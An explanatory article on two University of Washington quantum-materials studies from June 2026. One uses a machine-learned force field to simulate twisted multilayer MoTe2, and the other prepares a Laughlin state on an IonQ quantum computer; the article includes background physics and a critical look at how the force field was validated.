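# Two University of Washington Studies of Quantum Materials, One with AI and One with a Quantum Computer (June 2026)

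## What was published in June 2026, and the physics behind it

In June 2026 a group at the University of Washington in Seattle published two studies of quantum materials, solids whose useful properties come from the collective quantum behaviour of their electrons. The first appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 2 June, with Yueyao Fan, a doctoral student in materials science and engineering, as lead author. Lingnan Shen, a doctoral student in physics, led the second, which appeared in *Nature Communications* on 8 June. Ting Cao, an associate professor of materials science and engineering, was senior author of both. Di Xiao, who chairs the same department, co-authored both and is a corresponding author with Cao on the preprints. The university names Amazon and the US Department of Energy as the funders.

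In *Layerwise Stratification and Band Reordering in Twisted Multilayer MoTe2* (2025), the preprint of the PNAS paper, Fan, Zhang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the forces on atoms in stacks of molybdenum ditelluride (MoTe2), and used it to simulate stacks of up to ten sheets with a twist in the middle. The two sheets that meet at the twist distorted much more than the sheets outside them, and in a four-sheet stack the electrons in those two sheets hardly mixed with those in the outer sheets. In *Realization of fermionic Laughlin state on a quantum processor* (preprint, March 2025), Shen, Lin and colleagues prepared the Laughlin state, a known exotic state of electrons, on a quantum computer made by IonQ. Their measurements on six simulated electrons agreed well with an exact calculation.

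The two studies used AI and a quantum computer separately, although some news reports gave the impression that they were combined. Fan's team ran its simulations on conventional supercomputers. Shen's team tuned its quantum circuit by numerical simulation on ordinary computers, without machine learning. "The next step is to bring these tools together," Cao said in the university's announcement.

The two studies overlap more in funding than in methods. Both preprints list the same Department of Energy contract in their acknowledgements. Only the second lists support from Amazon, which provided cloud credits and time on the quantum hardware. Two of that paper's five authors, Mao Lin and Cedric Yen-Yu Lin, work at Amazon Braket, the company's quantum computing cloud service.

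### Twisted sheets and flat bands

All solids obey quantum mechanics, but physicists reserve the term "quantum material" for those whose quantum behaviour shows up at a scale that people can measure and use, such as superconductors and unusual magnets. MoTe2 is a semiconductor that peels into sheets three atoms thick, each with a layer of molybdenum between two layers of tellurium. A single sheet is a fairly ordinary material, but two sheets stacked with a small twist between them behave differently.

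When two identical grids, such as two layers of net curtain, overlap at a slight angle, a much larger pattern appears as their lines move in and out of alignment. In crystals, physicists call this pattern a moiré superlattice. Its period is L = a / (2 sin(θ/2)), where θ is the twist angle and a is the spacing of the atomic grid, about 0.35 nanometres in MoTe2. A twist of 3.7° gives a period of about 5.4 nanometres, so each repeating cell of the two-sheet stack contains roughly 1,400 atoms. At 2°, each cell contains nearly 5,000.

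The pattern matters because an electron's energy depends on which atoms lie above and below it. This energy varies across the moiré cell, and the spots where it is lowest form a new, coarse lattice that can hold electrons. In the stacking these experiments use, each cell has two such spots, one in each sheet, and together they form a honeycomb. The atoms also shift slightly from the positions set by the geometry to lower their energy, which physicists call lattice relaxation, and this changes the pattern of high and low electron energy. *Polarization-driven band topology evolution in twisted MoTe2 and WSe2* reports large-scale calculations in which relaxation qualitatively changed the electronic structure. An error in the atomic positions can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about the electrons.

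An isolated atom has sharp energy levels. When many atoms sit side by side in a crystal and electrons can hop between them, each level spreads into a range of allowed energies called a band, with gaps between the bands. Easy hopping makes a wide band. On a moiré lattice the sites are nanometres apart, so hopping is weak and the bands are narrow, or "flat".

In *Integer and fractional Chern insulators in twisted bilayer MoTe2*, Zeng, Xia and colleagues (2023) estimated that at a 3.4° twist the bandwidth, the range of energy electrons can gain or lose by moving, is about 8 millielectronvolts. Two electrons 5 nanometres apart in this material repel each other with an energy of some tens of millielectronvolts. Because the repulsion is larger than the bandwidth, it controls how the electrons arrange themselves. Photoemission measurements, which use light to knock electrons out and record their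 energy and direction, can directly check this flattening of the band. *Spectroscopic evidence of correlation and band flattening in twisted bilayer MoTe2* reports that the electrons' effective mass (their resistance to acceleration inside the crystal) peaked near 2°, about where theory predicts the flattest band.

Experimenters control how full the band is by applying voltages to nearby electrodes. In twisted MoTe2 they usually remove electrons from the topmost full band, and each missing electron, or hole, behaves like a positively charged particle. The filling factor ν is the number of carriers per moiré cell, with a minus sign for holes, so ν = −2/3 means two holes for every three cells.

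### Chern numbers and the Hall effect

A band has a shape as well as a width, and the shape is easiest to see through the Hall effect. When a current flows along a thin strip in a magnetic field perpendicular to the strip, a voltage appears across it. The ratio of that voltage to the current is the Hall resistance. It grows smoothly with the field in an ordinary conductor, but in a very cold two-dimensional sheet under a strong field it rises in steps, which is called the integer quantum Hall effect. At each step the Hall resistance equals h/(Ce²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge and C is a whole number.

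The physicist David Thouless and co-workers traced the whole number to topology. Each electron state in a band has a momentum k, and its wavefunction changes gradually as k changes. Carry the wavefunction around a tiny loop in momentum and it returns with a slightly shifted phase. The shift per unit area of the loop is the Berry curvature, Ω(k). Adding it up over all momenta in the band gives the Chern number:

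C = (1/2π) ∫ Ω(k) d²k

The Chern number is always an integer, just as a closed ribbon always has a whole number of half-twists. It cannot change gradually, so small changes to the material do not alter it. It changes only if the band touches another band. The Chern number equals the net number of one-way channels for electrons along the edge of the sample, which carry current without resistance.

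Duncan Haldane showed in 1988 that electrons hopping on a honeycomb lattice could have bands with nonzero Chern numbers without a net magnetic field, but something must still distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise motion. In twisted MoTe2, the bands for the two directions of electron spin have opposite Chern numbers, which cancel while both sets are equally full. If the carriers' spins align, the material becomes a magnet, one set is fuller than the other, and the Chern numbers no longer cancel. Strong repulsion in a flat band favours this alignment.

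### One-third filling and the Laughlin state

A strong magnetic field forces electrons in a flat sheet into circular orbits and restricts their energies to a series of perfectly flat bands, called Landau levels. Each level can hold one electron per quantum of magnetic flux, h/e, through the sheet. When a level is exactly full, the next electron has to go into a higher one, and the energy gap between the two levels explains the integer steps.

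In 1982 experimenters found a step at one-third filling, with a Hall resistance of 3h/e². A picture of independent electrons cannot account for it. In a flat level that is one-third full, every way of distributing the electrons over the orbitals has the same energy, so there should be no gap and no step. Only the repulsion between electrons can tell the arrangements apart. This is the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Robert Laughlin explained it in 1983 by writing down a wavefunction for all the electrons at once:

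Ψ = ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ · exp(−Σ|zᵢ|²/4ℓ²)

Here zᵢ = x + iy is the position of electron i written as a complex number, ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field, and the product runs over every pair of electrons. The exponential holds the droplet together. Electrons are fermions, particles that cannot share the same state, so Ψ must vanish when two of them meet. A first power in the product would be enough for that, but the third power makes Ψ vanish much faster, and the probability of finding two electrons close together falls as the sixth power of the distance between them. This keeps the electrons apart and their repulsion energy low.

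The exponent also determines the filling. For N electrons, the highest power of any one coordinate is 3(N − 1). Each power from zero to that maximum corresponds to one orbital, so the state occupies 3N − 2 orbitals. For large N, this is about one electron per three orbitals. Six electrons occupy 16 orbitals, which is why Shen's circuit has 16 qubits.

Jainendra Jain later proposed one picture that covers many fractions. Each electron binds two flux quanta and becomes a "composite fermion", which responds only to the leftover field. At one-third filling there are three flux quanta per electron, so one is left over, and the composite fermions exactly fill one of their own energy levels. The same reasoning predicts steps at fillings m/(2m ± 1) for whole numbers m, including 1/3, 2/3 and 3/5.

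The Laughlin state is a liquid, with no fixed pattern of electrons. It is incompressible, meaning that squeezing in extra charge takes a finite energy. Adding one flux quantum through the liquid opens up one more orbital. Since an orbital holds a third of an electron on average, this leaves a small deficit that carries a charge of e/3 and moves around like a particle.

These particles are anyons. Swapping two identical bosons leaves their wavefunction unchanged, and swapping two identical fermions multiplies it by −1. Those are the only options in three dimensions, but in two dimensions, swapping anyons multiplies the wavefunction by some other phase. For the particles of the one-third Laughlin state, that phase is e^(iπ/3), a third of the way from boson to fermion. More complicated states can have non-Abelian anyons, whose swaps can turn one quantum state into a different one. Designers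 of topological quantum computers most want this kind, which the Laughlin state does not have.

### The 2023 observations in MoTe2

A flat band with a Chern number of 1 closely resembles a Landau level. If the band is partly filled and the repulsion between electrons is strong enough, it should be able to host a fractional quantum Hall state with no external magnetic field. Theorists call such a state a fractional Chern insulator. For years, experimenters had seen these states in graphene structures, but only under magnetic fields of about 5 tesla or more.

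In *Signatures of Fractional Quantum Anomalous Hall States in Twisted MoTe2 Bilayer*, Cai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), including Cao and Xiao, reported signatures of fractional quantum Hall states without a magnetic field. Working at the University of Washington with two MoTe2 layers twisted by 3.7°, they shone a laser on the sample and recorded the light it gave off, which dims and shifts to higher energy when the carriers lock into an insulating state. This happened at ν = −1 and −2/3, and more faintly at −3/5. They then applied a magnetic field B and tracked how it changed the carrier density n at which each state appeared. The Streda formula, C = (h/e) ∂n/∂B, relates this change to the state's Hall conductance. The density stays fixed for an ordinary insulator, but for these states it shifted with slopes matching C = −1, −2/3 and −3/5, and the shift continued down to zero field.

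(A fractional C sits awkwardly with the definition above. The band's own Chern number is still a whole number. The fraction describes the interacting state inside the band, and gives its Hall conductance in units of e²/h.)

At Cornell, Zeng and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in a 3.4° stack, using a neighbouring sheet of another semiconductor to sense how much energy it took to add each carrier. Their slopes gave C = 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.63 ± 0.08. The uncertainty is understandable because, at their carrier density, changing the magnetic field by one tesla shifts even the C = 1 state by less than a hundredth of a carrier per moiré cell.

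Both experiments inferred the Hall conductance from a thermodynamic formula. Testing it directly required electrical measurements, which needed better contacts to the material. In *Observation of Fractionally Quantized Anomalous Hall Effect* (2023), Park, Cai and colleagues, again including Cao and Xiao, added electrodes that heavily doped the contact regions with holes. At zero field, they measured a Hall resistance of h/e² at ν = −1, to within 0.1%. They measured 3/2 times h/e² at ν = −2/3, to within 1%, and 5/3 times h/e² at ν = −3/5, to within 3%, while the resistance along the strip stayed small. In the same month, Xu, Sun and colleagues, a team centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported both effects in *Observation of integer and fractional quantum anomalous Hall effects in twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2023).

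Four experiments with three kinds of probe leave little doubt that the fractional states exist, but the size of their energy gap is less certain. Park and colleagues put the gap of the −2/3 state at 23 ± 7 kelvin, whereas Zeng and colleagues reported 0.6 millielectronvolts, or about 7 kelvin. The samples had different twist angles and the two methods measure the gap differently, so the results do not necessarily conflict. In either case the states are delicate. In Park's device, the Hall resistance at zero magnetic field began to deviate from its exact value above 1 kelvin.

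In a Landau level, two-thirds full is the same as one-third empty, and an exact symmetry turns the Laughlin state of electrons into a Laughlin state of vacancies. A moiré band lacks that symmetry, so its two-thirds state may be less closely related to the Laughlin state. The missing symmetry also has large consequences for the one-third state, which is the most robust in a Landau level but which nobody could find in twisted MoTe2 for years. In *Optical signatures of -1/3 fractional quantum anomalous Hall state in twisted MoTe2*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported magnetism at ν = −1/3 that survives only to about 2.4 kelvin, and a shift with magnetic field that an ordinary insulator would not show. They describe the slope of this shift as only qualitatively consistent with theory, and they have not measured a Hall resistance. Their calculations favour a Laughlin-like liquid over the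 main competitor, a charge density wave, in which the carriers freeze into a regular pattern.

Evidence for anyons in the material is also partial. *Correlated Quantum Phenomena in Confined Two-Dimensional Hexagonal Crystals* (2026) reviews light-emission measurements at −2/3 and −3/5, where the binding energies fit charges of e/3 and e/5. Directly observing what happens when two anyons swap places remains difficult.

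Two-sheet MoTe2 loosely connects the physics of the two June papers. It has the kind of bands that Fan's team calculated, but the team studied thicker stacks and did not compute any fractional state in them. Although no property of MoTe2 entered the model used by Shen's team, the material also has a state closely related to the one they prepared, the textbook Laughlin state of electrons in a Landau level.

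### Why such electrons are hard to compute

Each orbital is either empty or occupied, so two orbitals have four possible configurations, three have eight, and every further orbital doubles the count. A quantum state can be a superposition of all of them, so an exact description needs a separate number, called an amplitude, for each. The 16 orbitals in Shen's experiment have 65,536 configurations, of which 8,008 contain exactly six electrons. A laptop can easily handle that many, so the team could check its results by exact diagonalization, which solves a small quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer. Twelve electrons in 34 orbitals have about 548 million configurations, and 33 electrons in 100 orbitals have around 3 × 10²⁶, too many to store in any conventional computer's memory.

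Shen and colleagues write that exponential complexity fundamentally constrains classical methods. This is true for exact solutions but a little too strong in general. Approximate methods can compress the list when distant parts of the system share little entanglement (quantum correlation), and for some quantum Hall problems they handle well over 34 orbitals.

A quantum computer does not have to store this list of amplitudes. Its basic unit, the qubit, is a physical system with two states, 0 and 1, that can also be in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² and |b|² are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. Describing N qubits takes 2ᴺ amplitudes, the same number as for N orbitals, so each qubit can represent one orbital, with 1 for occupied and 0 for empty. *Observing ground-state properties of the Fermi-Hubbard model using a scalable algorithm* describes the standard way of doing this, the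 Jordan-Wigner transform, and its drawback, which is that tracking the minus signs that fermions pick up when they swap turns some simple electron hops into operations on several qubits.

Measuring the register gives a single string of zeros and ones, not the amplitudes, so the experimenter has to prepare and measure the state again, usually thousands of times, to estimate an average.

Programs for these machines consist of gates, which are brief controlled operations on one or two qubits. The CNOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1, and it can entangle the two when the input is a superposition. In IonQ's machines, each qubit is a pair of internal states of a charged atom held in a vacuum by electric fields, and laser pulses perform the gates. The pulses are never perfect, and stray fields disturb the atoms between them. These disturbances are called noise, and their effects build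 up over successive gates. The Max Planck Institute of Quantum Optics reported an accuracy of 99.75% for two-atom gates on a different kind of hardware in *When fermions swap places* (2026). At that accuracy, a run of 300 gates would finish without an error slightly less than half the time, compared with about once in a hundred runs at 98.5%.

Fan's team did not need all those amplitudes to find where the atoms settle in a twisted stack. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing a material's electrons and forces from quantum mechanics, works with the overall density of the electrons and treats each one as if it moved alone in an effective field. This approximation is too crude for a Laughlin state but generally good enough for the forces between atoms. However, the computing time for a conventional DFT calculation grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms.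 Fan and colleagues report how far the atoms shift in a ten-sheet stack at twists as small as 0.96°, where a single moiré cell holds about 107,000 atoms.

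## Training a force field on three layers to simulate ten

To find where the atoms settle in a twisted stack, a program calculates the force on each atom, moves the atoms a little along those forces, and repeats until the forces almost vanish. DFT gives reliable forces but is too slow for ten sheets. Fan's team therefore ran DFT on a small three-sheet stack, trained a model on the resulting forces, and used the model in place of DFT on the thicker stacks. The numbers given here for the model come from the November 2025 preprint, and the journal version may differ in detail.

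### How fast the cost of DFT grows

A DFT calculation starts from a guess at the electron density. The program computes the effective field that this density creates, solves for each electron's wavefunction in that field, and combines the results into a new density. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing. It then calculates the force on each atom from how the total energy would change if that atom moved.

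Computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms largely because no two electrons may share a state, so the program must keep every wavefunction distinct from all the others. Doubling the number of atoms doubles the number of wavefunctions, which makes four times as many pairs to compare. Each comparison also takes twice as long because the wavefunctions spread over a cell twice as large, so the total work increases eightfold. *Distilling universal machine-learning potentials for moiré lattices across one million atoms* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the Washington group's follow-up study, gives the same roughly cubic growth for the usual type of DFT calculation on crystals.

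The number of atoms depends on the twist angle θ. Each sheet of a moiré cell holds about 1/(2 sin(θ/2))² units of MoTe2, and each unit has three atoms, so

N ≈ 3 × (number of sheets) / (2 sin(θ/2))²

At 6.01° this gives 91 units per sheet, or 819 atoms in a three-sheet stack, the cell Fan's team used for training. Ten sheets at 3.89° have 217 units each, or 6,510 atoms in total. At 0.96° the formula gives the 107,000 atoms mentioned earlier. The angles look odd because two atomic grids realign exactly only at particular twists. As a check, the formula gives about 12,600 atoms for two sheets at 1.25°, close to the 13,000 quoted in the group's 2024 study, *Polarization-driven band topology evolution in twisted MoTe2 and WSe2*.

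The ten-sheet cell at 3.89° has about eight times as many atoms as the training cell, so a single DFT force calculation on it takes about 500 times as much computing time. Fan's team ran 5,500 force calculations on the training cell. In that time, they could have run eleven on the ten-sheet cell, and relaxing a structure usually takes dozens or hundreds. At 0.96°, one calculation on the ten-sheet cell would take about 400 times as long as all 5,500 training calculations.

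Direct DFT can still handle fairly large two-sheet cells. *Transfer learning relaxation, electronic structure and continuum model for twisted bilayer MoTe2* describes DFT calculations at twist angles down to 2.88°, where the cell has about 2,400 atoms, and machine-learned relaxation from there down to 1.1°.

### From an atom's surroundings to the force on it

A force field is a function that takes the positions of the atoms and returns the force on each one, without calculating the electrons. Classical force fields use fixed formulas, often with only a few adjustable numbers. Huang and colleagues consider them too inaccurate for moiré work because they inaccurately predict how the energy changes as one sheet slides over another. A machine-learning force field replaces the fixed formula with a much more flexible function, usually a neural network, with many parameters fitted to DFT results.

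Most such models rest on one assumption, that the energy of a solid is a sum of contributions from its atoms, each of which depends only on the neighbours within some cutoff distance:

E = Σ Eᵢ(neighbours of atom i),  Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The network receives a description of the neighbours' distances and directions that stays the same when the whole crystal is rotated or when two atoms of the same element swap places. It returns the energy Eᵢ, and the slope of the total energy gives the forces. No step of the calculation uses the size of the cell, so a network trained on 819 atoms also runs on 107,000. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so it increases about 130-fold. With DFT, the same increase in size would multiply the computing time by about two million.

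The main text of the preprint does not name the type of network. The group's 2024 study used Deep Potential, a common neural-network design, with a cutoff of 10 ångströms (1 nanometre). Neighbouring sheets of MoTe2 sit about 7 Å apart and each is about 3.6 Å thick, so a 10 Å sphere around any atom reaches the sheets above and below but stops just short of the next ones. A model like this has no direct way to represent longer-range forces, such as those between the patches of electric charge that build up in different parts of a moiré cell.

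### Why three sheets are enough, and one gap

A model of this kind is reliable only for surroundings like those in its training data, and teams working on moiré materials have chosen that data in different ways. In its 2024 study, the group trained its model on two-sheet stacks at a 6° twist, then used it to relax stacks with twists as small as 1.25°. The graphene model in *Memorization of Strain-Induced Moiré Patterns in Vertical van der Waals Materials* was trained on stretched and unstretched stacks as well as twists from 21.79° down to 6.1°. In *DPmoire*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) released open-source software that builds such models automatically, and used it to make force fields for MoTe2 and its chemical relatives.

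In *Transferable dispersion-aware machine learning interatomic potentials for multilayer transition metal dichalcogenide heterostructures*, Shaidu, Naik and colleagues (2025) had already built a force field for multilayer stacks of this family of materials. According to a Berkeley Lab summary (2025), they trained it on small cells by active learning, adding DFT calculations where the current model was least trustworthy. According to the same summary, the force field is about as accurate as DFT on moiré structures of more than 1,000 atoms.

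How well a force field carries over to new twist angles depends on its training structures. In *An Atomic Cluster Expansion Potential for Twisted Multilayer Graphene* (2025), Wang, Clark and colleagues found that a graphene model trained on general-purpose data was unreliable at arbitrary twist angles. Training on small structures with a local twist solved the problem.

Fan's team wanted a model that would work for thicker stacks as well as other angles. In their n+m stacks, n sheets lie twisted on top of m sheets. Within each block, every sheet points the opposite way to its neighbours, an arrangement called 2H stacking. Where the blocks meet, the two facing sheets point the same way except for the twist, and the team calls this contact R-type. A stack of any thickness has exactly one R-type contact, and all its other contacts are 2H. The smallest stack that contains both is 1+2.

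Fan and colleagues could also have trained on two separate two-sheet structures, one for each type of contact. They preferred the 1+2 stack because it contains the two contacts in equal numbers and because its forces include some influence from a sheet two places away.

One twist angle can represent many because a small patch of a twisted stack looks much like two untwisted sheets with a sideways offset. The offset changes steadily across the moiré cell. With 91 units per sheet, the 6.01° cell contains 91 different offsets, spaced a little under 0.4 Å apart, before the atoms move. A cell at a smaller angle covers the same range of offsets in finer steps.

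However, this argument covers each contact separately, and an atom can be close to two contacts at once. In the 1+2 stack, the top sheet has empty space above it and the R-type contact below. The middle sheet lies between the R-type contact and the 2H contact, and the bottom sheet has the 2H contact above it and empty space below. No sheet in this stack has 2H contacts on both faces, whereas six of the ten sheets in a 5+5 stack do.

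This gap is probably small. A tellurium atom on one face of a sheet is only about 3.4 Å from the sheet it touches but about 7 Å from the sheet on the far side, so the nearer sheet's influence should dominate. Still, the exact surroundings of most sheets in a ten-sheet stack were absent from the training data.

### The training run

The team generated its data with ab initio molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms using forces from DFT. At each step, the program calculates the forces and moves the atoms for a tiny interval according to Newton's laws. The team ran 5,500 steps on the 1+2 cell at 500 kelvin. The heat moves the atoms away from their resting positions, where the forces are close to zero, so that the model has larger forces to learn from. If each step lasted the usual one or two femtoseconds, the run covered 5.5 to 11 trillionths of a second.

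Fan and colleagues then randomly picked 80% of the snapshots, about 4,400, for training. Each snapshot has 819 atoms with three force components per atom, so the model had nearly 11 million numbers to fit. Many of these numbers are similar because atoms barely move from one step to the next. The remaining snapshots would therefore make a weak test, as almost every one has a near-duplicate in the training set.

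During training, the network predicts the energy and forces for a snapshot, and the program compares them with the DFT values and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The group's 2024 model went through a million of these adjustments, each based on a single snapshot.

### Checking the forces against DFT

Fan's team then tested the model by running DFT on two stacks that were not in its training data. One was a 1+2 stack with the twist reduced to 4.41°, to test the change of angle, and the other was a 2+2 stack at the original 6.01°, to test the change of thickness. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and DFT forces, was below 0.03 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) for the first stack and below 0.04 eV/Å for the second. The atom counts in the table follow from the formula above.

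| Stack | Twist | Atoms per cell | Force error against DFT | Surroundings covered by the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+2 (training) | 6.01° | 819 | – | – |
| 1+2 | 4.41° | 1,521 | below 0.03 eV/Å | over 80% |
| 2+2 | 6.01° | 1,092 | below 0.04 eV/Å | over 95% |
| 5+5 | 5.09° | 3,810 | not reported | over 99% |
| 5+5 | 3.15° | 9,930 | not reported | over 99% |
| 5+5 | 1.41° | about 50,000 | not reported | over 99% |

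The model's errors are roughly a tenth or less of the forces on single atoms at 500 K, which typically reach several tenths of an electronvolt per ångström. The errors are similar to that of the 2024 model, which was below 0.04 eV/Å on a two-sheet stack at 5°.

The 2+2 test is less demanding than it looks, because every sheet in it has the same contacts as a sheet in the training stack. The two inner sheets have the R-type contact on one face and a 2H contact on the other, and the two outer sheets have one 2H contact and one free face. A 1+3 stack at the same angle would also have had 1,092 atoms and needed about as much DFT computation, but it would have included a sheet with 2H contacts on both faces, which the training stack lacks.

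These errors are also measured against DFT, which has errors of its own. The standard approximations do not properly capture the weak van der Waals attraction that holds the sheets together, so researchers add one of several corrections. The group's 2024 study used a common one called D2. The work on transfer learning in two-sheet MoTe2 compared D2 with a correction that depends on the electron density, and found that the bandwidth changed smoothly with twist angle when the second was used. A force field trained on DFT with one of these corrections reproduces that correction's errors, and comparing it with the same kind of DFT will not reveal them.

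### Does a ten-sheet stack resemble the training data?

Without DFT forces for the ten-sheet stacks, Fan and colleagues asked how closely the atoms' surroundings there resembled those in the training set. They used a measure from Schwalbe-Koda, Hamel and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free estimation of completeness, uncertainties, and outliers in atomistic machine learning*, which borrows the idea of entropy from information theory. In that theory, an event carries more information the more surprising it is. The measure gives a number for how surprising the surroundings of an atom would be to someone who knew only the training data:

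δH(Y) = −log Σᵢ K(Y, Xᵢ)

Y stands for the surroundings of one atom in the new structure, and the Xᵢ are the atomic surroundings in the training set. K is a similarity score that equals 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. If two training examples each have a similarity of 0.6 to Y, they add up to 1.2. The logarithm of 1.2 is positive, so δH is negative and Y counts as covered by the training set. If nothing in the training set is similar to Y, the sum is tiny and δH is large and positive.

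By this measure the training data covered over 80% of the surroundings in the 4.41° test, over 95% in the 2+2 test, and over 99% in relaxed 5+5 stacks at all three angles tried. Fan and colleagues conclude that the training set is complete and the predictions for thick stacks are reliable.

The 99% figure, the highest of the three, comes from an easier comparison, so it does not mean that ten sheets are better covered than three. The team took the surroundings for the first two tests from molecular dynamics, with the atoms in thermal motion, but relaxed the ten-sheet structures so that every atom was at its resting place. Atoms at rest are much more likely to resemble something in a set of 4,400 heated snapshots. Of the two cases that have both coverage and error figures, the 2+2 stack has the better coverage but the looser limit on its error. Two cases, with only upper limits for the errors,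 are too few to establish a pattern.

The ten-sheet test is also somewhat circular, because the force field itself produced the structures. If a slight bias in the force field let the atoms settle in the wrong places, the resulting structures could still resemble the training examples. The score depends only on positions, so it would be the same for a well-trained model and a badly trained one. It can also turn negative without any good match, since a thousand training examples with a similarity of 0.001 add up to 1.

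The measure can detect the gap described earlier, the sheets with 2H contacts on both faces, only if its description of an atom's surroundings extends far enough. A molybdenum atom sits in the middle of its sheet, a little over 5 Å from the nearest atoms of the sheets above and below. A description limited to 5 Å would leave those sheets out, so it would be the same whatever lay on either side.

The measure is still useful. Willimetz and Grajciar (2025), in *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a related score on a range of materials and models. It reliably flagged structures unlike the training data and agreed well with the conventional method of training several models and looking for disagreement between them. A high coverage score is good evidence that a model is not making large errors, but much weaker evidence about errors of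 a few hundredths of an electronvolt per ångström. It is also the main evidence available for the ten-sheet stacks.

In Fan and colleagues' simulations, the distortion of the two sheets at the twist barely changed as the stack grew from four sheets to ten, which they take as further support for training on 1+2. But these simulations used the same force field, so the result shows that the method is self-consistent but cannot independently confirm it.

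### Small force errors and wrong positions

Fan's team needed the model to predict the final positions of the atoms correctly, and a small average force error does not guarantee that. The forces that shape a moiré pattern are much weaker than the forces of thermal motion, and they act in the same direction over thousands of atoms. A model can get the large, rapidly changing forces right and still be slightly but consistently wrong about the weak ones.

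Huang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in October 2026. They tested ten universal force fields, which other groups had trained on large collections of ordinary crystals, and found average force errors between 0.018 and 0.086 eV/Å on heated moiré structures. They then relaxed two-sheet MoTe2 at a 4.41° twist, in a 2H-like arrangement, with four of these models and with DFT. In the DFT result, the gap between the sheets was 0.140 Å wider where metal atoms lay over metal atoms than where they lay over tellurium. The four models gave differences between 0.025 and 0.084 Å. Even the best model underestimated the difference by 40%, although its force error of 0.018 eV/Å is lower than either limit that Fan's team reported.

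The comparison with Fan's model is loose. Huang's team heated its structures to 1,000 K and left the van der Waals attraction out of the forces, so the two sets of errors measure somewhat different things. The universal models' training data also contained almost no structures in which one sheet slides over another, whereas Fan's training cell is full of them. The lesson still applies, because the main text of Fan's preprint compares only forces with DFT, not the relaxed positions that matter. Relaxing even a four-sheet stack with both the model and DFT would test those positions.

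Huang and colleagues did make that test for their own model. They fine-tuned one of the universal force fields, continuing its training on 710 DFT-labelled structures. *Fine-Tuned Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials for Structural and Vibrational Properties* (2026) describes a wider move towards such pretrained models, so that researchers don't have to build one from scratch for each material. In an experiment with structures at a single twist angle, eight examples roughly halved the force error. The error then fell only as the number of examples to the power −0.29, so each further halving would take about eleven times as much data.

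With the full training set, the error fell to 0.0075 eV/Å, and the predicted difference in spacing in MoTe2 was 0.144 Å, compared with 0.140 Å from DFT. The fine-tuned model was less accurate for the related material molybdenum disulphide, predicting 0.046 Å instead of 0.067 Å.

Models this accurate use a lot of memory, and the most accurate universal model filled the memory of a large graphics processor at about 2,000 atoms. Huang's team therefore distilled the fine-tuned model into a network less than a tenth of its size. They used the fine-tuned model to label nearly 22,000 more structures, without new DFT calculations, and trained the smaller network on these and the original 710. The smaller network's force error is about 20% higher, but it can simulate a million atoms on one processor at under ten seconds per step.

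At that scale, memory would hardly limit the thickness of a stack, since a million atoms would be enough for about 1,500 sheets at 3.89°, or more than 90 at 0.96°. The University of Washington describes Fan's method as able to simulate "dozens of sheets of atoms", while the thickest stack in the preprint has ten sheets of MoTe2, or 30 planes of atoms. Thicker stacks would mostly add sheets with 2H contacts on both faces, the one arrangement that neither the training stack nor the force tests included.

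## What the simulated stacks showed

As a twisted stack relaxes, its atoms shift sideways, so the low-energy regions of each moiré cell grow and the others shrink. Fan and colleagues used their force field to calculate how deep this shift reaches in stacks of up to ten sheets. They then calculated how the electrons behave only for 2+2 stacks.

### How far the distortion reaches

For each sheet, the team averaged the sideways displacement of the molybdenum atoms. In 5+5 stacks with twists between 2° and 5°, the two moiré interface layers moved the most. Displacement fell by about 0.1 Å from each of them to the next sheet, then much less from the second sheet to the fifth. At 3.89° the interface layer moved 4.5 times as far as its neighbour, which, with the 0.1 Å drop, implies displacements of roughly 0.13 Å and 0.03 Å. At 0.96° the outer layers moved nearly as much as the interface layers,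 with a ratio of only 1.3.

Extra sheets also did little to reduce the displacement of the interface layers. With one more sheet on each side, these layers kept over 85% of the displacement they had in a 1+1 stack, and further sheets made almost no difference.

Continuum elasticity, which treats the stack as a continuous, springy block, suggests a different outcome. A thicker block is stiffer, so it should resist the distortion more. Each sheet also pulls on the next, so the strain should fade smoothly with distance from the twist. *Multi-layered atomic relaxation in van der Waals heterostructures* (2022) reports measured distortions that continued past 18 layers in graphene twisted by about 0.14° on graphite.

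Fan and colleagues argue that elasticity does not account for the difference between the R-type contact at the twist and the 2H contacts elsewhere. They suggest that at 2–5° the moiré cells are too small to pass much stress to the next sheet. Below about 1°, the low-energy regions grow into large domains that give the strain longer paths to spread along. They present this explanation as consistent with the trends but untested.

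The conflict with elasticity may be smaller than the preprint suggests. In a uniform elastic solid, a distortion that repeats with period L along the surface fades with depth z as

u(z) ∝ exp(−z/λ), with λ proportional to L

The distortion from a short moiré pattern fades quickly with depth because neighbouring regions pull the deeper atoms in opposite directions. The moiré period is about 5.2 nm at 3.89° and four times as long, 21 nm, at 0.96°. If the distortion shrinks by a factor of 4.5 from one sheet to the next at the larger angle, it would therefore shrink by the fourth root of 4.5, about 1.5, at the smaller one. The simulation gave 1.3. The graphene sample had a period of about 100 nm, so its deep distortion fits the same rule.

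The size of the first drop also doesn't show whether the stack behaves like a uniform solid or divides into two groups. If the second sheet moves only 0.03 Å, the movement can fall by at most another 0.03 Å across the sheets beyond it. The ratio between the second and third sheets' movements would be a better test, since it should also be near 4.5 in a uniform solid but much closer to 1 if the stack divides into two groups. Elasticity is a weaker explanation at the smallest angles, where the outer layers move a lot but adding more of them barely changes the interface.

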